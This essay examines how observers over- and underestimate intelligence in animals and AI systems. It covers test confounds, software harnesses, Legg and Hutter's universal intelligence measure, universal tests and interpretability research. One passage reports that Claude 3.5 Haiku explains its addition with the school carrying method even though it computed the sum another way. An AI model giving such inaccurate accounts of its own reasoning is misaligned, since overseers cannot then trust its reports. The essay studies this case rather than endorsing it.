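De Waal coined the word anthropodenial for the refusal, before looking at the evidence, to accept that people and other animals share some characteristic. He meant it as the counterpart of anthropomorphism. An accusation of anthropodenial is strongest when the animal is a close relative, because, as Sober argued, common ancestry is a reason to expect similar mechanisms. It is weaker when the agent is a machine, because machines share no ancestry with people.

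The researchers who laid the strings flat assumed, without noticing, that gibbons could pick up a string as easily as other primates. This was not anthropodenial, because they had not refused to consider that gibbons might be intelligent. Observers can therefore underestimate an agent's intelligence by treating it as too similar to us as well as by treating it as too different.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined another term, anthropofabulation, in 2013. As Millière and Rathkopf explain it, it combines a human-centred definition of a mental ability with an exaggerated idea of how well humans perform. The observer then finds that an animal falls short of a standard that most people would not meet either.

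In one test of whether dogs can keep track of a hidden object, an experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and shows the dog that the container is empty. Dogs often fail to find the reward, and early researchers concluded that they could not keep track of hidden objects. Voudouris and colleagues report that later research found the task faulty because the container distracts dogs, which track it instead of the reward. Studies using several other measures suggest that dogs do have the ability. Conjurors distract people in much the same way, but nobody concludes that the audience cannot keep track of hidden objects. It would be anthropofabulation to count the mistake against dogs while overlooking it in people.

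The remedy is to give people the same test, which Mancoridis and colleagues, for instance, did not do in their study of potemkin understanding.

### Two biases about language models

Millière and Rathkopf describe two ways of underestimating language models. The first, which they call auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a model that fails a test of some ability must lack it. The second, mechanistic chauvinism, is to assume that a model's method cannot be general if it differs substantially from the human one, however good the results are.

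Psychologists who study people recognise that a test can overstate or understate ability, since a student may pass by cheating or fail through nerves. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who study language models use the distinction between performance and competence almost entirely to explain away successes. They suspect that the motive is to restrain anthropomorphism, which they consider respectable, but they don't think one bias corrects another. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) similarly suggests that critics in linguistics may be premature in using the distinction to dismiss language models as irrelevant to theories of human language.

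A program cannot be nervous, but other auxiliary factors, meaning those outside the ability under test, can lower its performance.

The form of a question can hide a model's ability. To test whether a model is sensitive to grammar, a researcher can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is the better sentence, or check which one the model assigns the higher probability. The psychologists Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared these methods in 2024 and found that models often did better when tested by probability. Answering the question also requires being able to talk about grammar, which many fluent speakers find difficult too.

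Language models can also make mistakes because they process text in chunks called tokens. A common number such as 100 or 99 may be a single token. Voudouris and colleagues explain that this makes a sum such as 100100100 + 999999 harder, because the model does not receive the digits one at a time, as a person reading the sum would. Models do much better when researchers reduce this problem. A person adding long numbers in Roman numerals would also make mistakes, and these would be poor evidence that she could not add.

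A model can also fail a test because it is limited in how much work it can do before it answers. Many models do much better if they can write out intermediate steps. Millière and Rathkopf give an example that does not involve writing. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as the researchers choose. One question described someone who was putting glow sticks into jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. When asked what was too big, the model favoured the jars after a few rounds and the glow sticks, the correct answer, after more. An observer who had stopped the model early would have concluded that it lacked common sense.

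A model may also contain a good method that something else disrupts. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network to do addition on a clock face, the same kind of task that Zhong and colleagues used. At one stage the network had formed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier still interfered. Its results on new sums did not fully improve until further training removed those memorised answers. Nobody could have told from its wrong answers alone that it had a general method, which is why Millière and Rathkopf recommend examining the inside of a model as well as its behaviour.

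Mechanistic chauvinism is the mistake of discounting a system's success because its method is not human. Suppose a network adds by a method no person would use. If the method works for new numbers, as a table of stored sums would not, its strangeness is no reason to deny that the network can add. The unintended rules that Beger and colleagues found in reasoning models should be judged the same way. A rule about the second smallest number is suspect because it may fail on the next puzzle. If it solved every puzzle that the intended rule could solve, its oddness would not matter.

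### Nested sentences and altered alphabets

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb "are" belongs to "keys", although two other nouns come between them. Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models. But the people had been given instructions, practice and feedback, while the models started with no explanation of the task.

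Andrew Lampinen repeated the test in 2023 and gave the models a few examples first. Millière and Rathkopf report that the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more layers than the people had faced. The earlier comparison was therefore between people who knew the task and models that might not have.

The examples probably showed the models what sort of answer the experimenter wanted, since a few examples could hardly teach a system the grammar of nested sentences from nothing. The models also succeeded on more deeply nested sentences, which suggests that they were not just copying the examples. It is still possible that the examples taught the models the ability instead of revealing it, but the same is true of the people, who had practised too.

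The dispute over altered alphabets is harder to settle. In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person on several kinds of analogy, including letter puzzles. For example, if ABC changes to ABE, then MNO should change to MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell reordered the alphabet and found that the models did worse. If the new alphabet begins K, T, B, R, W, F, and KTB changes to KTW, then TBR should change to TBF. The analogy is the same, but the solver can no longer rely on familiarity with the usual alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

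Webb and colleagues replied that the altered puzzles also require counting along an unfamiliar list, which the models could not do reliably without a tool such as a code interpreter. On this account, the models could work out the analogy but miscounted positions in the alphabet. Millière and Rathkopf add that people also have to track positions, but can look back at the printed alphabet. The same demand may therefore have little effect on people but greatly reduce a model's accuracy.

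This reply explains the drop only if counting is separate from analogy, and the two sides could reasonably disagree about that. A model that recognises every analogy but can't count to two in a new alphabet will still give wrong answers. Whether the failure comes from counting or analogy matters to someone asking if the model can reason by analogy, but not to a user who just needs the right answers.

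The two explanations predict different results. If counting is the only obstacle, a model should recover when the experimenter numbers the letters or lets it use a counting program, but should still fail when a puzzle needs a new analogy that it cannot find. If the model has only learned patterns in the ordinary alphabet, numbering the letters should help much less. Neither result would show that the model reasons by analogy the way people do.

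### One model, two scores

A language model's score can also depend on the software around it. Suppose a test puts an agent into unfamiliar computer games, where it has to work out the rules and goals by playing. People can win all of the games. The same language model wins 60% of them with one software set-up and 95% with another, so the higher score does not mean that the model has improved.

The difference is in the harness, which van Duijn and colleagues define as the code that wraps around a language model and may prepare its instructions, call external tools and keep track of what has happened so far. They treat an agent as a language model plus its harness. Suppose the first harness is a standard one that the testers use for every company's models. The second comes from the model's own developer and has extra features for managing the context, which is the record of earlier events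 that the model can use when choosing its next move.

Identical test conditions can suit some candidates better than others, as they did when researchers laid the strings flat for every species. Using only the 60% to compare models is sensible if the purpose is to rank them under identical conditions. But if something other than poor reasoning made the model lose track of earlier moves in the standard harness, 60% underestimates what it can do under suitable conditions.

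The higher figure may instead overstate the model's ability. Keeping a record of earlier moves seems no more objectionable than giving a student paper. But deciding which events to record can be part of solving a puzzle, and if the harness did this well, some of the score would be due to the harness. Testing other models in the same harness, as far as it can accommodate them, would help show how much it contributes. If a much weaker model also scored close to 95%, the harness would account for most of the score. If the weaker model still did badly, the harness would seem to be removing an obstacle, as raising the strings does, rather than pointing to the answer.

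Which figure better shows the model's competence depends on what the observer wants to know. For someone who will use the model with its developer's software, the relevant agent is the two together, and 95% is the better guide to how it does on tasks of this kind. For someone who will use other software, 60% may be closer. Neither figure measures the language model by itself, because the software affects both scores. A reader who saw only the lower figure would probably underestimate the model, while one who saw only the higher figure might credit the model with something the software contributed. The scores also don't show how the model would do on a different kind of task.

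### Strange intelligence

People also underestimate machines because of single mistakes that no person would make. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that such mistakes are much weaker evidence against intelligence than they seem. They call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it resembles ours and strange to the degree that it differs. An agent can be familiar outwardly, by doing intelligent things the way we do, or inwardly, by using the same mechanisms. A dog is more familiar than an octopus, and they consider AI stranger than either.

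They reject the common view that machines progress along a single scale, from narrow programs through human-level intelligence to something higher. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence as success at reaching goals in different environments. There are many goals and environments, and nobody has a non-arbitrary way to weight them. Suppose a person scores 4 for reading a thousand pages quickly and 9 for tidying an unfamiliar kitchen, while a machine scores 10 and 2. If both tasks count equally, the person averages 6.5 and the machine 6. If reading counts twice as much, the person averages 5.7 and the machine 7.3.

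If intelligence were a single scale, someone who mistook a strawberry for a toy poodle would seem to be near the bottom of it, and we would expect little of them at other tasks. Programs that classify pictures make mistakes of this kind when somebody has altered an image in ways people cannot see, and some critics conclude that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that the mistakes show only that the programs have blind spots. They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people don't notice. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody takes those as proof that we lack general intelligence.

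The same argument applies to successes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that an excellent IQ score does not justify crediting a machine with a broad, humanlike set of abilities, because the correlation between IQ scores and other abilities was found in people. A defender of machines therefore cannot use their argument to dismiss failures while still treating successes as evidence of such abilities.

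How much a mistake tells us also depends on how it was found. Suppose that a program misclassifies one picture in 100,000, and a critic searches through a million. He will find about ten mistakes and can publish them together, though a user might go for years without seeing one. The ten mistakes are weak evidence about how the program handles ordinary pictures, but they matter much more if somebody might search for them on purpose. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, mentions programs that play the board game Go better than any human but have a weakness that an opponent can exploit. Such a program can play excellently against people who play normally and still play poorly against somebody who knows the weakness.

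Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim that surprising errors do not refute general intelligence "on their own". The qualification matters because if a defender called every failure a blind spot, no result could count against a machine. Under Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition, an agent that fails in many different environments reaches fewer goals and so has less general intelligence. One absurd answer should make an observer doubt the machine's answers to similar questions, but a hundred absurd answers on unrelated subjects should make the observer doubt that it has general intelligence, provided the questions were not chosen for being difficult for machines.

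AI may also not be stranger than an octopus in every respect. A language model has learned from human writing, and in conversation it is much more familiar than any octopus. This mix of the familiar and the strange may explain why some of its errors are so surprising. When a model has talked like a neighbour for an hour, people expect it to make the kinds of mistakes a neighbour would make. They do not expect an octopus to answer like a neighbour, so they are not shocked when it fails to.

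### Whether the word still applies

One possible objection is that we learned the word "intelligence" by applying it to people, so it is unclear what justifies using it for a machine that succeeds and fails at different tasks than people do and uses different methods throughout. Millière and Rathkopf consider a version of this objection in which human thought is the only appropriate standard for judging language models, because it is the only undisputed example of thinking with language and the models learn from what people write.

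They accept that research has to start with human abilities, but they distinguish between using these abilities to decide what to look for and making them a condition of success. The philosopher Ali Boyle calls a concept used in the first way an "investigative kind". A researcher might begin with human memory, look for something similar in a model and find a process that stores and retrieves information in a different way. She can then revise her idea of memory or introduce a new term, depending on which explains more. If she had defined memory as something that happens in a brain, no experiment could have shown that a machine had it.

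We use the word "fly" for insects, birds and bats, even though they evolved flight separately and have very different wings. The word "intelligence" is harder to extend in this way, because anyone can see whether something stays in the air, while people disagree about what intelligence requires. But they disagree much less about particular abilities, because they can check whether a sum is right or whether a gibbon gets the banana. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success for the task, and that standard need not include how people do the task. We can then use "intelligence" for success across many tasks, as Legg and Hutter do, without requiring the agent to resemble us.

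The observer still has to choose the tasks. De Waal, as quoted in Scientific American's *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart*, thinks it unfair to ask whether a squirrel can count to ten if counting plays no part in its life. It would be a mistake to treat counting as the measure of a squirrel's intelligence, though saying that a squirrel cannot count, if true, would not be under-attribution. But an observer who tested every agent only on what it normally does would find them all intelligent, so he has to include some unfamiliar tasks.

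The objection is right about some abilities. Whether a letter of condolence is tactful depends on how people feel when they read it, so a machine cannot be tactful in a way that has nothing to do with people. It is also not a factual mistake to use "intelligence" to mean only a mind like ours. But if a machine lacks "intelligence" in that sense, it follows only that the machine is unlike us, not that it can't do difficult things.

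### Which error to prefer

No observer can avoid both errors completely, so an observer may want a rule that favours one of them. Rushing finds such a rule in the arguments of several critics of AI, such as Emily Bender and Gary Marcus. Under this rule, passing a behavioural test is no evidence that a machine has a general cognitive ability, unless there is a theoretical reason to think the test relevant. The reason might be that the machine has some special feature, such as a connection between its words and the things they stand for. Critics who reason this way want to correct for people's readiness to see minds everywhere. But organisations such as METR use behavioural tests to look for dangerous abilities, including deception, and most of their results would not count as evidence under the rule.

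Rushing's objection is that the rule has an absurd consequence. Let H be the hypothesis that the machine has the ability, E the event that it passes the test, and A the special feature, with ¬ meaning "not". He expresses the rule as four conditions:

1. P(H | E) = P(H), so a pass by itself is no evidence.
2. P(H | E, A) > P(H | A), so a pass is evidence if the machine has the feature.
3. P(H | ¬E, ¬A) < P(H | ¬A), so a failure counts against a machine that lacks the feature.
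4. P(H | E, A) > P(H | E), so the feature makes a pass more impressive.

He proves from these that P(A | ¬E) > P(A | E), which means that a machine that fails the test is more likely to have the special feature than one that passes.

An example with invented numbers shows why. The table gives the probability that a machine has the ability.

| | Passes the test | Fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 0.8 | 0.6 |
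| Lacks the feature | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Suppose that a machine with the feature has the ability with probability 0.8 if it passes and 0.6 if it fails, and that the probabilities for a machine without the feature are 0.2 and 0.1. Passing then makes the ability more likely whether or not the machine has the feature. If half of the machines that pass have the feature, the probability that a passing machine has the ability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A pass is no evidence overall only if failing machines also have the ability with probability 0.5, which requires 80% of them to have the feature, since 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. Rushing comments that a rubbish bin would then become more likely to have the feature by failing to answer our questions.

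A cautious critic might say instead that a pass is very weak evidence. Rushing replies that if a pass raises the probability of H by a small amount ε, then

P(H | E) − P(H | ¬E) = ε ÷ P(¬E)

If ε is 0.01 and half of all machines fail, those that pass are only two percentage points more likely to have the ability than those that fail. In most such cases, something close to the original absurdity returns. The gap can be large only if failure is rare; with the same ε, it is 50 points if 2% fail. Rushing thinks such a low failure rate would make sophisticated behaviour implausibly common.

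This second argument is less convincing than the first. Answering questions fluently is rare among objects in general but common among language models, and an observer who knows he is testing a language model should use the rate for language models. He may also have good evidence that models without the ability often pass a particular test, as in the example of the calculus exam. A pass is then weak evidence of the ability. Rushing's case therefore counts against discounting all behaviour in advance, but it leaves room for discounting particular tests that are easy to pass without the ability. He similarly advises observers to ask how the behaviour might have come about under their best theories, and to become less confident in those theories when a machine does something that was unlikely under them.

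Deciding what is probable still does not settle what to do, because the two errors can have very different costs. Let p be the probability that the agent has the ability, C_over the cost of treating it as having an ability it lacks, and C_under the cost of treating it as lacking an ability it has. If correct decisions cost nothing, attributing the ability has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_over, and not attributing it has an expected cost of p × C_under. Attributing it is the cheaper choice when

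p > C_over ÷ (C_over + C_under)

Suppose a company is deciding whether to guard against a program that might be able to break into its network. Unnecessary precautions would cost 1 unit and a break-in would cost 4, so the company should take precautions if it thinks the probability that the program has the ability is above 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. Suppose the company is also deciding whether to let the program run the network. Relying on a program that cannot do the job would cost 4 and failing to use one that can would cost 1, so the company should rely on the program only if it thinks the probability that it can do the job is above 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8.

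If the company puts both probabilities at 50%, it should guard against the program and also refuse to rely on it. These decisions are consistent because the company uses the same estimate of the program in both, and the rule concerns only how to act. A fixed presumption against attributing abilities would leave the company unguarded, while a fixed presumption in favour would lead it to rely on the program. Such presumptions are reasonable only where the same kind of mistake is nearly always the more harmful one.

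The company can also pay for a better test. At 50%, the expected cost is 0.5 with precautions and 2 without. A test that revealed for certain whether the program could break in would avoid the cost of needless precautions, so it would be worth up to 0.5. A test that able programs often failed for irrelevant reasons would be worth less, and might be worth nothing if its result could not change the decision.

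## Tests that rely less on the human model

An observer who does not trust their own model of people can rely on it less by defining intelligence mathematically without mentioning people, by designing experiments in which rival mechanisms would behave differently, or by examining the mechanism directly. Researchers have tried all three, and each still depends on some human choices.

### Intelligence as a sum over environments

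Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence into a formula. An agent repeatedly chooses an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's aim is always to collect reward, so a tester sets a task by deciding what earns it, much as an experimenter feeds a rat for pressing a lever. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

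V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The sum includes every environment that a program can describe, including those that involve chance, and each extra bit in K(μ) halves an environment's weight.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones because they think an intelligent agent should expect simple patterns. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter point out that 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests, so a preference for simplicity is already part of what these tests measure as intelligence.

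A toy case with three environments and invented numbers shows how the formula works. The chess program presses buttons at random when it is not playing chess. The simple learner keeps track of which button has given the best rewards, and the learner with a memory also takes its own last press into account.

| Environment | Weight | Chess program | Simple learner | Learner with a memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
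| Press the same button every time (K = 3) | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Alternate between two buttons (K = 5) | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Play chess (K = 10) | 1/1024 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.079 | 0.128 | 0.141 |

The chess program comes last because perfect chess adds less than 0.001 to its total. Legg and Hutter likewise rank a very basic learner above Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, because Deep Blue could not exploit even trivial patterns outside chess. An observer who assumed that chess requires general intelligence, as many people did in the 1970s, would have ranked Deep Blue higher.

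### Choices the formula leaves open

Legg and Hutter call their measure "in no way anthropocentric". The formula contains no reference to people, and it does not depend on abilities that go together in people also going together in other agents. But somebody has to choose how to weight the environments, and that choice can determine how agents rank.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the measure favours agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments have a K above 100, yet those with a K of 100 or less almost completely determine the score. An agent that excelled at complicated tasks but was careless with trivial ones could therefore rank below a less intelligent agent that did the trivial ones reliably.

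Another difficulty is that no program can calculate K for every environment. A tester can find a short program that describes an environment, but cannot in general prove that no shorter one exists, because some shorter programs may run for ever and no general method can identify which. Legg and Hutter therefore present the formula as a definition, not a usable test. They suggest approximating it by testing an agent on a large sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that also counts how long a program takes to run. Legg and Veness later built a test of this kind, described in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

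K also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to describe the environments. Changing the language changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but even a few bits can change the weights a lot. Suppose a language has a built-in command for chess, so that K is 2 for chess, 5 for pressing the same button and 7 for alternating. The chess program now scores 0.270, the learner with a memory 0.035 and the simple learner 0.032, so the chess program has moved from last to first even though all three agents behave exactly as before.

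Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine brings its score as close as one likes to the maximum. Such a machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment that permanently stops giving reward once the agent departs from the favoured behaviour. In a simpler example, 99.9% of the weight goes to an environment where one first move leads to full reward for ever and the other to none. An agent then scores above 0.999 if it makes the good move and below 0.001 if it makes the bad one, whatever else it can do. Hutter had helped to devise the measure, but he and Leike conclude that it is "entirely subjective".

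Leike and Hutter agree that these contrived reference machines should count as unnatural. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. That may be true, but Leike and Hutter knew of no satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. An ordinary programming language would be a sensible choice, but people designed those languages to make what they care about easy to write.

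The formula also doesn't remove the many-to-one problem in testing. Legg and Hutter accept that even Block's lookup table would be intelligent if it scored highly, but a tester can try only some of the environments. Leike and Hutter use a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less. They point out that an agent could score well by memorising what an ideal agent would do for a fixed number of early steps and acting arbitrarily after that.

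### One test for every kind of agent

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, tried to turn these ideas into a practical test for any agent, including people, animals, machines and extraterrestrials. The examiner can stop at any time, and a longer test gives a more precise score. The tasks become harder and faster when the agent does well. Each environment must be balanced, so that an agent acting at random has an expected score of zero. Otherwise, an agent could score well just because some environments gave every agent high rewards.

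One advantage of this approach is that difficulty can be defined without reference to how people perform. In an ordinary IQ test, a question is hard if many people get it wrong. Hernández-Orallo had earlier designed a test of letter series, the C-test, in which difficulty depends on the complexity of the pattern. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between one series that runs backwards through the alphabet and another that moves forward two letters at a time. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small, narrow program that scored respectably on many IQ tests, and the same kind of program could still do well on the C-test.

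A test for every kind of agent must also present the same task in different ways. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) therefore distinguishes the task, which must be identical for all agents, from the interface, which the tester adapts to each one. A fair interface must not add or hide information about the task. By this standard, the strings lying flat on the ground were a bad interface for gibbons.

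The right interface for an agent is not always obvious. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome, which leaves a person conscious but almost completely paralysed. People assumed she was in a vegetative state until someone realised she could spell out words by blinking. If it can take so long to find a way to communicate with another person, testers may easily miss the right interface for an unfamiliar animal or machine.

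### People against a simple learning program

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified version of the test to 20 staff and doctoral students from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates from experience the reward for each action in each situation. Participants moved among three to nine connected cells. Two other characters, Good and Evil, moved around the same cells in repeating patterns, leaving positive and negative rewards respectively. Nobody told the participants which character was which, so they had to work it out and predict where Good would go.

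The researchers tried to keep human associations out of the interface. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a skull for Evil would have given the answer away, while Q-learning received the contents of the cells as data. There were 20 tests of seven exercises each. Q-learning took all of them, and a different person took each one. People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, on a scale where 1 is the maximum and random play would average 0. The difference was not statistically significant.

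Insa-Cabrera and co-authors said that they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and that the test must therefore have failed to capture the real difference between it and the colleagues they compared it with. They had good reasons to doubt the test. It used few environments, the patterns were simple, and they had tuned Q-learning for this kind of task by trying 400 combinations of settings. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later added that the prototype test had no social element, and that it might well be universal but did not measure intelligence properly.

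But they would probably not have looked for these faults so eagerly if people had won easily. They checked the test against their prior opinion that people are far more intelligent than Q-learning, so they used the human standard to interpret the scores after removing it from the questions. This can be reasonable, just as someone whose new thermometer gives the same reading for ice and boiling water should doubt the thermometer. But a universal test is meant to correct our opinions about unfamiliar agents, and it cannot do this if we reject every result that surprises us.

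Legg and Hutter wondered whether people might score no higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from human senses. People might be far better than Q-learning in the world they live in but no better in an average abstract environment. A fairer way to judge the test would be to see whether its scores predict how well agents do in many kinds of new environments, including ones unlike the test, although somebody would have to choose those environments too.

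### Experiments that separate rival mechanisms

An observer can also use an ordinary test differently, by listing the mechanisms that could have produced a behaviour and then choosing a case in which they would produce different behaviour. Pfungst did this by testing Hans on questions that the questioner could not answer. The method requires rival explanations precise enough to yield different predictions, but not a general definition of intelligence.

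Research on infants is a good example because infants, like animals, cannot be given instructions or say why they did something. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts a dispute that began in 2007, when Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a simple puppet play. A wooden circle with googly eyes tried to climb a hill and kept sliding back. In one scene a triangle pushed it to the top, and in another a square pushed it down. When the infants could then reach for either shape, almost all reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that infants as young as six months prefer those who help others.

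They had considered simpler explanations, such as a liking for upward movement, and the infants showed no clear preference in the control experiments. But in 2012 Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the circle bounced when the helper got it to the top but not in the other scene. The infants might have simply liked the bouncing. Scarf and colleagues varied where it occurred, so that the two explanations would lead to different predictions.

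| When the circle bounces | Prediction if infants prefer helpers | Prediction if infants like bouncing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the top, after help | Choose the helper | Choose the helper | Mostly the helper |
| At the bottom, after being pushed down | Choose the helper | Choose the hinderer | Mostly the hinderer |
| In both scenes | Choose the helper | No preference | About even |

The original experiment corresponds to the first row, where both explanations predict the same choice, so only the other two conditions could separate them.

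Hamlin replied in 2015 with further experiments, which indicated that small differences in Scarf's version might have prevented the infants from seeing that the circle was trying to climb the hill. If so, the infants may have shown no preference for the helper because they did not recognise any helping. In 2024, researchers in 37 laboratories published a repeat of the original study with many more infants, and found no significant difference between how often infants chose the helper and the hinderer.

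Mitchell calls this a strong negative result for the original claim. It is strong evidence against a reliable preference for the helper in this kind of test, but weaker evidence about whether infants can tell helping from hindering. An infant might notice the difference and not care which puppet to hold, just as an elephant might recognise itself and not care about a painted mark. The result also does not show that Scarf's explanation was right, because if infants have no reliable preference, there may be nothing for the bouncing to explain.

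The dispute also shows that experimenters still rely on the human model when they think of explanations to test, and an experiment can separate only the explanations that somebody has thought of. To an adult, a circle that bounces at the top of a hill probably seems to be celebrating, so the bounce looks like part of the story rather than a separate cue that might attract an infant. Nobody published a test of that cue for five years. By Moore's theorem, no finite set of results can eliminate every rival explanation.

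### Finding rivals that people would not think of

Mitchell recommends six habits for studying infants, animals and machines. Researchers should watch for their own anthropomorphism, because what looks like a happy smile on a monkey is a sign of terror. They should doubt their own explanations and design controls for the alternatives, vary the questions, and be curious about the mechanism behind a score. They should ask whether something unrelated to an ability is keeping the subject from showing it. They should also study mistakes and publish negative results.

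She thinks that disputes like the one about the puppets are too rare in AI research, where reviewers often dismiss replications as lacking novelty. Following her advice makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will notice the next confound like the bounce, particularly if the people who design the controls did not make the original claim.

Knowing how an agent learned can also suggest rival explanations that would not occur to somebody thinking about people. Language models learn by predicting text, so *Embers of Autoregression* tested whether a model would make more mistakes when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text. An agent that simply followed the right procedure would do equally well on two equivalent tasks, even if the answer to one was less likely. GPT-4 made more errors when the correct answer was less likely to have appeared in its training text. It may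 still have had a procedure that competed with a tendency to produce familiar text, but the result counts against the idea that the procedure alone produced the answers.

### Looking inside

When two mechanisms would give the same answers, or nobody can think of a question that separates them, the observer can examine how the agent works inside. Zhong and colleagues did this to distinguish two ways of adding in small networks. Language models are far larger, but in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced parts of what happens inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

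The researchers built a more readable approximation of the model from components called features, each of which tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced how features influenced one another and the final answer. To check these explanations, they suppressed or strengthened features in the original model to see whether its output changed as expected.

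In one of their examples, the model added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92. The other worked out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught at school, adding the 6 and the 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

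If a child gave that answer and explanation, an observer would reasonably conclude that she had carried the 1. But Claude could have learned the explanation from people's writing, while learning to add by whatever method worked. People also misreport how they reached an answer, but a child who has practised carrying on paper usually has some basis for saying that she did it.

The internal evidence also helps to show whether the model had only memorised sums. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for adding a 6 and a 9 were also active in texts that did not look like sums. One was a list of academic references, in which the year of an article could be calculated from the journal's volume number. The model was therefore reusing the same arithmetic in different settings, which memorised sums would not explain. It had a partly general method for adding, though not the one it described.

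These methods have serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues said their tracing gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the readable approximation may work differently from the original model. A pattern inside a model may also play no part in its answers, and this is still possible for the similar states that Mondorf and colleagues found in 2026.

### Whose concepts are the labels?

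A sceptic could object that looking inside a language model still depends on human interpretation. Lindsey and colleagues named features by looking at what activated them and finding human descriptions that fitted. If people read too much into a conversation, they may also read too much into a feature when they call it "a sum near 92".

The objection is right about where the labels come from, but researchers can test them. If a feature carries the last digit of a sum, replacing it with the feature for a different digit should change the last digit of the answer but not its approximate size. If something else happens, the label is wrong or incomplete. An interpretationist's description of an agent has to pass the same kind of test, but with features, researchers can also intervene on the part they have described.

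Research on the board game Othello shows how a human label can mislead and how researchers can correct it. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of legal moves, with no description of the board. The model's internal states nevertheless contained a record of the position, and altering that record changed which moves the model predicted. But when the researchers labelled the squares as black, white or empty, as a human spectator would, simple methods of reading the record worked poorly, so they needed a more complicated one. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that a simple method worked well if they labelled each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

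Someone who had tried only the simple method with the human labels might have concluded that the model did not keep track of the board. The wrong concepts would have led them to under-attribute, even though they were examining the mechanism directly. The better label still came from people, but they kept it because it worked, not because it matched how they see the board.

Internal evidence can also suggest a better behavioural test. A person who forgets to carry when adding 36 and 59 will answer 85. A model that adds as Claude 3.5 Haiku does could give the same answer if its estimate were too low, because the last digit would still be right, so this mistake alone does not distinguish the two methods. Adding 32 and 45 involves no carrying, so forgetting to carry cannot cause an error there, but a bad estimate could still turn 77 into 67 or 87. An observer who knew only how people add would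 have little reason to look for that error.
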